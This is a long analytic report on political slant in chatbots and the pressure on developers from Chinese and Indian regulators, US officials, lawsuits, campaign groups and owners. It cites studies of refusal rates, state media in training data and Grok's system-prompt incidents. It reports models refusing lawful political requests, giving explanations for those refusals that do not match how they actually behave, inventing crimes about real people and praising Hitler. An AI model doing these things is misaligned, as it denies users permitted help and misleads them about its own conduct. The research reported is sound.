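The federal government has a stronger legal case as a customer than as a regulator. The three groups concede that the government may generally choose which speech to buy, so the purchasing order may be lawful even if the FTC's proposal is not. In practice, though, buying and regulating could have similar effects. Purnell and Thierer argue that a large state's rules can become national ones because companies generally can't make a separate version of a model for each state. The federal government's requirements as a large customer could spread in the same way, unless developers keep a separate version for the government.

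The administration and some of its critics are close to agreeing on disclosure of system prompts. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing one, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a law could probably require companies to publish theirs. The prompt already exists, so publishing it would not require a company to admit to an ideology or accept an official's idea of accuracy. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Such a rule would expose the crudest kind of steering, instructions to take a side, but not a slant that came from the training text or the raters.

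## Governments that punish criticism, and how their rules reach chatbots abroad

xAI could take Colorado to court before the state's AI law applied to anyone. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to satisfy the government first. Altman conceded in 2023 that there might be pressure to build a biased system, and China's rules are the clearest example of it. The bias in question is political slant, here a model's greater willingness to help people criticise some governments than others.

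### China's rules

The Chinese central government regulates chatbots mainly through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also requires developers to prevent discrimination based on, for example, ethnicity, belief, sex or age. A developer could therefore break Article 4 if its model scored women lower because of their sex or called Taiwan a country.

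*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the government enforces this. Any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then audits companies and can fine them or shut them down. During a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic content.

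A national standard sets the details of the test before release, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) from CEIAS, a Slovak research institute on Asia. Developers submit 2,000 questions covering several categories of risk, including discrimination and violations of core socialist values. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, and a refusal can count as acceptable. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, but companies probably write those themselves. A cautious developer can therefore train a model to refuse far more than the law requires and still pass. By November 2025, 611 services had completed registration.

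### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than refusals. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

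The gap depended much more on where the developer was based than on the language of the questions. This suggests that censored Chinese training text isn't the whole explanation, since switching to English should then have removed most of the gap. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not just refusing everything. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and Pan and Xu say their study can't prove the cause.

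Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test on newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and, much as in a matched-résumé test, changed only the city names and the word for the government, so any difference in refusals must come from the place.

| Where the developer is based | Request about China | Same request about a foreign democracy | Same request about an invented place |
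|---|---|---|---|
| China (4 models) | 86% refused | 24% | 29% |
| United States (4 models) | 23% refused | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request used Chinese city names, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express a view. The refusal rate was 54% versus 24% for pro-government requests, and 66% versus 42% for anti-government ones. Political scientists have found that China's internet censors similarly often leave criticism alone but remove posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than the censors, since they refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government. Most of them could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests, so confusion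 doesn't explain the refusals. Developers may have decided that refusing too much is safer than refusing too little.

Counting refusals can miss much of this. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton found a similar problem with news topics, in a test they wrote up for a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). No model refused anything, but when asked for a social media post answering "no" to a question, the DeepSeek and GPT models wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time.

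The effect also extends to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. On the ten most affected topics, the average share of such answers across the four models rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.

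Those rates are rough because Claude graded the answers, each question was asked only once in each language, and the models were accessed through an intermediary service that may have added instructions. But Alibaba's Qwen did it only about 14% of the time on the same ten topics, in either language, so the law doesn't force every developer to the same result. Taiwan is the exception, since Qwen began even an answer about the island's food by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

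### India's complaint about Gemini

Officials can also pressure a developer over a single answer. In February 2024, a user in India asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts call fascist. It gave a more guarded answer when asked the same about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

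On 1 March the ministry told platforms to get explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to the Indian public. It also told them to make sure their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after the industry protested. Google announced in the same month that Gemini would restrict answers about India's coming election, but it had set out plans for such limits the previous December, so the minister may not have prompted the decision.

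Chandrasekhar had a reasonable complaint if Gemini was blunter about Modi than about Trump. The fair remedy would have been to apply one standard to all leaders. But a government that threatens a company with criminal law gives it a reason to protect that government's leader, which makes the model more biased.

### The Oversight Board's test

Most people outside China don't use a Chinese chatbot, and India's complaint concerned an answer about its own prime minister. The more worrying possibility is that American models have picked up other governments' restrictions and apply them everywhere. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the most detailed test of that possibility so far. The Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about what may stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

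In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether to support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

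The targets came from ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each jurisdiction the Board named an office, a person, an institution and the government as a whole, and it sent every request five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 answers. The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia to cloud services hosted mainly in the United States.

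Software labeled each answer as a refusal or as compliant, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time. A limerick that only praised its target counted as a refusal.

| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the gap for critical material was statistically significant. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive jurisdictions. The margin of error runs from 2.75 to 27 times, so the odds were clearly higher, but it is uncertain by how much.

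The average also hides very different models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Board gives for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

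GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but almost equally, so it was unhelpful but not biased in this sense. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote everything they were asked to. Evidently a developer can build a capable model without this bias, which supports Altman's view of what the technology can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness between the American left and right, but it had the widest gap of the eight models in this test.

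Some models justified refusals with rules they didn't apply to other leaders. Claude refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, and in one refusal it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi Jinping, once on the ground that it doesn't attack or critique world leaders, but it wrote every flyer against Trump and Charles. In another case it wrote that it couldn't produce anything that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws" (laws against insulting a monarch).

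The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it. Such explanations can still do harm, because someone who reads that a chatbot never criticises any head of state has no reason to suspect that it would have criticised a different one.

When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The models' stated reasons for these positions were mostly consistent. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in a restrictive jurisdiction, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually citing human rights, but it often advised against protesting.

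By contrast, whenever DeepSeek's models answered the question about protesting against Chinese authorities, their answer was that there were no good reasons to. Across all three opinion questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the authorities in all 60 of its answers about China. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its answers about China but only 2% of those about Turkey, so it did not favour governments in general. The results on opinions are less secure than those on refusals, because most of the answers came from models that rarely declined to give an opinion.

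### Censorship in the training text

American models could have picked up some of this from their training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced articles that Chinese officials had scripted or selected for the press. Text closely matching those articles appeared in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave in the other 88%.

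The researchers tested whether such text changes a model by further pre-training Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, in almost 80% of cases it answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction. In a separate test, nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For other questions, the split was about even.

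The pattern extends beyond China. In a study of 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly within its borders, commercial models were more favourable to the governments of countries with less press freedom when asked in the local language than when asked in English. This is only a correlation, and the models tested are old. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases typical of state media at higher rates than the models in that study.

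Small languages are probably the most exposed to state media, which make up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Chatbots that search the web can also draw on state media after training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that across 16 countries, 16.7% of AI systems' citations of a country's own outlets went to state-controlled media when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

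A government's speech rules can affect chatbots abroad without the government contacting an AI company. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). State outlets rarely charge readers, while many independent newspapers do, so developers who collect free text get more of the official view.

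### Why the cause is hard to identify

Training text probably explains only part of the Oversight Board's result, because the Board asked in English, where the influence of Chinese state media is weaker. Safety training may also contribute, because developers teach models to avoid helping with things that could get people hurt, and a protest in Saudi Arabia is dangerous. Nearly all the models that refused anything refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues also found that American models were more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion.

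The wording of the Board's request may have encouraged that caution. It described a protest in a particular country, such as Thailand, and then asked for a flyer. The Board stresses that it was asking from Australia, where such a flyer is legal, but a model doesn't normally receive a user's internet address. The request could reasonably be read as coming from someone in Bangkok who might go to prison for the flyer. Even so, a warning would have served that person better than a refusal, because it would have let them decide whether to take the risk.

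Criticising Taiwan's government is legal there, yet the ten models refused about 24% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Taiwanese law can't explain these refusals, and Beijing would be unlikely to object to a flyer attacking Taiwan's president. The most likely explanation is that some models, especially Claude, treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject and tend to refuse requests about it regardless of which side they favour.

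A company might also restrict its model deliberately, for example by telling it to avoid insulting a king, because it fears losing a market or having staff arrested. But one of Google's two models refused 30% of requests about restrictive governments while the other refused none, and a company-wide order should have affected both. Suzor, one of the Board members who led the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by developers could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

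The Board can't tell these causes apart because it saw only the models' answers, and each cause would produce more refusals about repressive governments. A developer could learn much more by sending the same requests to one model at successive stages of its training. If the gap appeared only after safety training, censored text would be a poor explanation.

The study has other limits. Its main finding depends on two request templates and ten jurisdictions, which the Board chose because they were clear cases. It tested models directly, with the cloud services' extra filters off, so people using the ChatGPT or Gemini apps may have seen something different. Developers have since released newer models, so the table of refusal rates may not reflect their current products well.

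Meta also funds the Board, through a trust it doesn't control, and competes with the other companies tested. The Board says Meta had no role in the research. Favouritism seems unlikely, since Meta's Llama was among the models with a wide gap, while two competitors' models had none.

### What governments have asked for

If officials were quietly asking companies to change a model's answers, the public would have little chance of finding out. The Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). It asked whether they had sought users' prompts or the answers users received, requested that particular content appear or not, or asked for a model to promote or avoid an opinion.

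None of the agencies supplied the information. South Africa's communications department never formally replied. All the Brazilian and German agencies, three of the four Indian ones, and Britain's Home Office and media regulator said they had no such information or no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding any. Britain's technology department said answering would cost too much and did not reply when the Board narrowed its request. India's Election Commission refused, citing trade secrets and commercial confidence, and refused again on appeal.

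An agency that says it has no records may never have contacted an AI company, so these replies are not all evidence of secrecy. India's technology ministry was among the agencies with nothing to supply, although its minister had publicly accused Google of breaking the law over Gemini. The ministry may not count a post on X and an advisory to the whole industry as contacting a company. If so, even honest answers to the Board's questions would omit the kind of pressure India is known to have used.

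Companies disclose more about government requests for users' data than about requests that concern their models' answers. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for prompts and replies they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to remove or restrict content, which says it may tell the users concerned. But Asare-Kyei found almost no information about what governments ask for. This lack of information matters more for chatbots than for social media, where outsiders can often notice that a post has disappeared. Only the person who asked a chatbot sees its refusal, and that person can't tell whether a government had anything to do with it.

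The Board wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect what models produce, and to tell users when a law or official pressure has shaped an answer. Social media companies already do some of this. They can also hide a post only in the country that bans it, and a chatbot company could do the same with a filter based on the user's location. A restriction learned in training is harder to confine, because it applies wherever the model is used, including in other companies' products. If the model learned the restriction from state media, the company has no government request to disclose, and it may not know about the restriction until someone asks the same question with different city names and compares the answers.

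## Pressure from officials, lawsuits, campaign groups and owners

People can also push an American AI company to change its chatbot even when no rule limits what chatbots may say. An attorney general can threaten an investigation, a plaintiff can sue for millions of dollars, and a campaign group can publish embarrassing answers. An owner can tell the engineers what to change. Most of these disputes are about political slant, though the lawsuits began with false statements about one man.

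### Officials

On 23 June 2025, the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Donald Trump last. Two weeks later, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta.

In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) called the answers "openly biased". He pointed out that Trump moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish relatives. The chatbots had cited other things, including Trump's use of the word "shylock" and his link to the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, according to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. Facts alone don't settle how to weigh these points against Bailey's.

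Bailey asked whether Microsoft had designed its algorithms to disfavour anyone for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He also demanded all documents about suppressing any input to produce a "deliberately curated response", and all documents explaining why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably. He threatened to use Missouri's consumer protection law against the companies, on the theory that they had advertised neutral facts and delivered something else. He also threatened them with the loss of a federal "safe harbor" for "neutral publishers". The federal law he seems to have meant protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and doesn't require them to be neutral.

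Bailey also wrongly told Microsoft that its chatbot, Copilot, had ranked Trump last. The campaigners had reported that Copilot refused to answer. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names only the other three chatbots as ranking Trump last, but still lists Copilot among those that gave "deeply misleading answers".

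Bailey would probably have lost in court. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who said that an official with the power to enforce consumer law cannot threaten to use it to change how a product ranks the president. The Supreme Court had ruled unanimously against a similar use of official threats in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York regulator pressured insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. Bailey's state had itself sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts.

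But a company may decide to give in because winning would cost more. Evelyn Douek of Stanford told Platformer that the formal rule doesn't help if companies would rather appease officials than resist them. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply. It is not publicly known whether any of the four companies changed a model because of the letters.

Montana tried this before Missouri did. The Montana Department of Justice (2024) wrote to Google on 28 February 2024, citing consumer protection and human rights law. By then Google had admitted the fault in Gemini's pictures of people, and a few days earlier it had stopped Gemini from generating them.

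In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies asking for their communications with the Biden administration, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies included Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not xAI. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, which calls the letters subpoenas, says he wanted five years of records about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

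It was fair of Jordan to ask whether Biden's officials had pressed companies to slant their models. If they had, the public should know, and a committee with subpoena power can get documents that the Oversight Board's freedom of information requests could not. In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, this time including xAI, that subpoenas also covered their contacts with the European Commission and European governments. The companies had already handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

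The search terms of 2025 are more worrying because "harmful bias" can refer to real faults, such as the hospital software's underrating of Black patients' needs, as well as to anything a censor might want removed. Engineers who expect Congress to read their emails about fixing such faults may decide not to do the work, or not to write about it. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of nearly every major AI model hold secular, progressive views and build them directly into its answers, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Several studies support his claim about the answers, finding a left slant in most of the chatbots they tested. There is less evidence that developers put the slant there on purpose, and models trained only to tell true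 statements from false ones have also leaned left. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance may have been making an exception for Elon Musk, the one owner "who's been caught doing it". Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that Democrats worry Trump's order on "neutral" AI could tilt chatbots to the right.

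### Campaign groups

Campaign groups can supply officials with evidence. MRC Free Speech America says two of its reports led to the Missouri investigation.

Its tests take little time or effort. It used one prompt on one day for the ranking of presidents. In July 2025, as NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* describes, it asked seven chatbots to say in one word whether various leaders were good. Forcing a one-word answer can exaggerate a slight lean, and the result of a prompt tried only once may just be random variation.

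Even so, MRC Free Speech America found some real faults. Meta AI ranked Joe Biden best on antisemitism while stating that its search results held no direct information about his stance. It ranked Trump last for going too far *against* antisemitism, by threatening Harvard's tax exemption. Even someone who dislikes Trump should be able to see that these reasons don't support the ranking. The group also complained that chatbots cited Trump's "very fine people" remark about a 2017 rally in Charlottesville without mentioning that he had condemned the neo-Nazis there. Grok did include that context, and anyone can check the other chatbots' omission against the transcript. The group also found that DeepSeek would not give a verdict on Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong, which fits the later research on Chinese models.

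Other complaints amount to disagreement with a chatbot's answer. MRC Free Speech America objected when three chatbots suggested that Trump should not open the 2028 Olympics, and when Gemini wrote that Independence Day could offend some people. The first complaint would be much stronger if the chatbots had given a different answer about a Democratic president.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organisation, uses much larger samples. For *Generating Hate* (March 2025), it asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta how far they agreed with a set of statements about Jews, Israel and conspiracy theories, and collected 8,600 answers from each. Meta's Llama did worst. Meta replied that people ask chatbots open questions rather than making them pick from a list, and Google said the ADL had tested a version meant for developers. These are common and fair objections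 to questionnaires.

A larger sample makes a result more precise, but it doesn't show whether the study measures the right thing. A model that agrees that Jews are plotting to replace white populations has a fault by almost any standard. Agreeing with a harsh statement about Israel's conduct may or may not show bias, depending on the statement, and many people, including many Jews, would dispute the ADL's judgement. The ADL's results on Jews are therefore more persuasive than its results on Israel. The ADL broadened its method for an index published in January 2026. The index used more than 25,000 conversations, including open questions and longer exchanges, to test how well six models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok lowest, with 21. The two studies are too different to show whether any company improved between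 them.

A chatbot's opinion of Trump proved to be a very poor test of whether it was antisemitic. When Grok ranked Trump best on antisemitism in June 2025, a vice president of the Media Research Center's free speech arm said that Musk had "greater clarity than his competitors". Twelve days after the group published that praise, Grok was calling itself MechaHitler.

### Lawsuits

Robby Starbuck campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. In August 2024, a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign posted a screenshot from Meta AI, and Starbuck found that the chatbot was telling people he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was in Tennessee that day. He asked Meta to retract the claim, investigate the cause, add safeguards and tell users about it (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*).

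According to his lawsuit, Meta let the falsehoods continue for months and then removed his name from the chatbot's written answers. He said this failed because the chatbot still supplied news stories that named him, and users could then ask about him. He sued in April 2025 for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised publicly and conceded that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

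Starbuck and Meta settled in August. Starbuck became an adviser to the company, and they said in a joint statement that they would work together on "ideological and political bias" as well as on false answers. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta would not disclose any payment or say whether it had other advisers of this kind. Starbuck described himself as "a voice for conservatives", according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

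It is hard to tell what Starbuck's advice changed. Meta was already trying to move its models away from the left before he sued. When it released Llama 4 in early April 2025, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on contested topics, as 404 Media reported. Llama 4 Maverick later came last in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but the model predates the settlement, so its score doesn't measure Starbuck's influence. The joint statement credits Meta with "tremendous strides" on bias but gives no figures.

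Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. He listed 22 false statements that he says its AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October, including that he had shot a man in the leg and had been accused of raping a minor. Google asked the court to dismiss the case without arguing that any of the statements were true. Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

At this stage a Delaware court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether he could conceivably win, so the judge has not ruled that Google defamed Starbuck. As a public figure, he will eventually have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His better evidence is that he had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and then sent two notices to Google's lawyers, the second two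 days before the first of the 22 statements.

Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics its executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe the same chatbot he accused of constantly making things up. Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the AI could understand its own design and had reported it accurately. Claims Journal (2026) quotes her calling the theory "sensational". She may be right under the procedural rules, but the admission is close to worthless as evidence of bias. A language model normally has no record of its developers' intentions or of what it told other users, and users can prompt it to produce a confession to almost anything. Google's internal documents would be far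 better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

A Georgia court had thrown out a similar claim against OpenAI in May 2025, but only after both sides had gathered evidence. The court found, among other things, that a reasonable reader would not have believed the false statement and that OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Parvini that a general disclaimer helps a company but doesn't excuse everything.

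Lawsuits like these give companies a good reason to take specific complaints seriously, because a falsehood repeated after a warning looks more like malice. They also make it tempting to stop the chatbot from discussing the person at all, as Meta first did. If companies did that routinely, users would learn less from chatbots about public figures who are willing to sue.

### Owners

xAI is the one company here whose changes outsiders have been able to follow closely. Its owner, Elon Musk, is not an outside force. He is entitled to decide how his own product behaves, and no one had to threaten him. But the Grok incidents of 2025 are the best evidence of how small a change can shift a chatbot's politics.

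In February 2025, xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Two bigger incidents followed on X, Musk's social network, where Grok replies to users in public:

| | Instructions at fault, according to xAI | What Grok wrote | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Give a specific response on a political topic | Claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, in replies about unrelated subjects | Someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation |
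| 8 July | Don't be afraid to offend the politically correct; match the tone of the user's post; reply like a human | Praise for Hitler, and the name MechaHitler for itself | An update had put old instructions back into use for about 16 hours |

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its checks on changes and set up a team to monitor the bot at all hours. It published the prompts, and in early July outsiders noticed a new line in them telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line once the Hitler posts began. In its apology on 12 July, however, it blamed the instructions in the table, saying they had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. If that is correct, the published prompt was only part of what was steering the bot.

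These explanations come from xAI, which never named the person behind the May change. The July explanation is at least technically plausible, because an instruction to match the tone of a post will produce vile replies to vile posts, even if nobody at xAI wanted praise for Hitler.

Musk's deliberate changes were milder and may be better evidence of what an owner can do. On 10 July, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

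The *New York Times* tested the wider effect that September by asking Grok 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC, using successive versions of Grok's published prompts. Between May and July, Grok's answers moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly social questions such as abortion. A few sentences in a system prompt were enough to change many answers, though not always in the direction Musk presumably wanted.

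Grok's political lean is harder to track after that, because its high score for even-handedness in November 2025 and its strong preference for Republican candidates a year later come from different kinds of test. The results don't show whether it moved further right in between.

Officials treated xAI gently. Bailey sent his letters about antisemitism the same week Grok praised Hitler, but Platformer noted that he had not written to Musk. Within days, xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

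### Evidence of a fault, or a demand for a conclusion

Altman said in 2023 that he both feared outside pressure and wanted it. The two are largely compatible, because some critics bring a developer evidence of a fault and others demand a particular answer. A complaint is a demand if only one answer would satisfy the person making it, and evidence if someone with different politics could check it and the complainant would accept the result of a fair correction, whatever it was.

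In the Missouri letters, Bailey mostly demanded a particular conclusion. He asked why Trump had come last and treated that result as proof that something had gone wrong. He could reasonably have argued that chatbots shouldn't rank presidents on antisemitism, since the answer depends on how one weighs very different acts. That complaint would have applied equally to Grok and DeepSeek, which had ranked Trump first in the same test, but he didn't ask the companies behind them to explain. Meta AI's odd reasons for its ranking were a fault he could have checked, but he didn't mention them in the letter to Microsoft or in his press release.

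Starbuck's case against Meta is harder to classify. His original complaint was evidence of a fault, because whether he was at the Capitol is a matter of fact, and the remedies he says he asked for would have suited a progressive activist just as well. The settlement went further and gave him a role in deciding how Meta AI handles politics. Chatbots make up crimes for all sorts of people, so a false claim about one conservative doesn't show that the model is biased against conservatives.

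His advice could still be useful, because a conservative activist will probably notice slanted answers that Meta's own staff miss. If he brings them examples they can test, he is supplying evidence, but if Meta adjusts its answers until he is content, it has accepted his conclusions. Users can't tell which happened, because the published statement doesn't cover what he recommended or how Meta judged it.

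Meta could test whether its chatbot has the political bias implied by the settlement. It could choose 200 conservative and 200 progressive activists of similar prominence, ask the chatbot the same questions about each, and count how many the chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. If it accused 20 of the conservatives and 5 of the progressives, Starbuck would have good evidence of political bias. If it accused 20 of each, Meta would have a serious accuracy problem that an adviser on ideology would not be the right person to fix.

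## Public input: how citizens' views are gathered and turned into rules for models

Public input is the organised collection of people's views on how models should behave. A developer can ask a sample of ordinary people, most of whom would never sue a company or join a campaign. Meta, by contrast, gained an adviser on political bias by settling a lawsuit with him. Altman admitted in 2023 that public input is also a kind of pressure, but the developer invites it, and it can come from people who have no stake in a particular answer.

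### Why developers ask

More than a billion people use AI, and a few employees at each company set the defaults, which are how a model behaves when nobody has told it to do otherwise. Defaults determine, for example, whether a chatbot gives its opinion on abortion or will write a joke about a prophet.

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) set out plans to improve ChatGPT's default behaviour, let users customise it within limits, and give the public a say in both the defaults and the limits. The company wrote that making all these decisions alone would break a promise in its charter to avoid "undue concentration of power".

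In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test ways of collecting public input on rules for AI models. In its January 2024 report on the projects, OpenAI said that public opinion had often changed quickly, that people with poor internet access were hard to reach, and that polarised groups found it hard to agree. It also formed a team to continue the work.

### Collective Constitutional AI

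Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing technology, ran the first large experiment that went from public votes to a trained model. They published it in October 2023 as Collective Constitutional AI.

It built on Constitutional AI, a method in which the model does much of the work that raters usually do. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares two answers to the same question, using a principle drawn at random from the list, and picks the answer that fits it better. Those choices then train a reward model. Anthropic had written its own list, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the experiment, members of the public supplied the principles:

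1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region.
2. The participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people one short statement at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. They could add statements of their own but could not reply to anyone else's, which leaves little room for quarrels. The organisers supplied a few statements to start things off. By the end there were 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.
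3. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, meaningless, off the subject or repeated.
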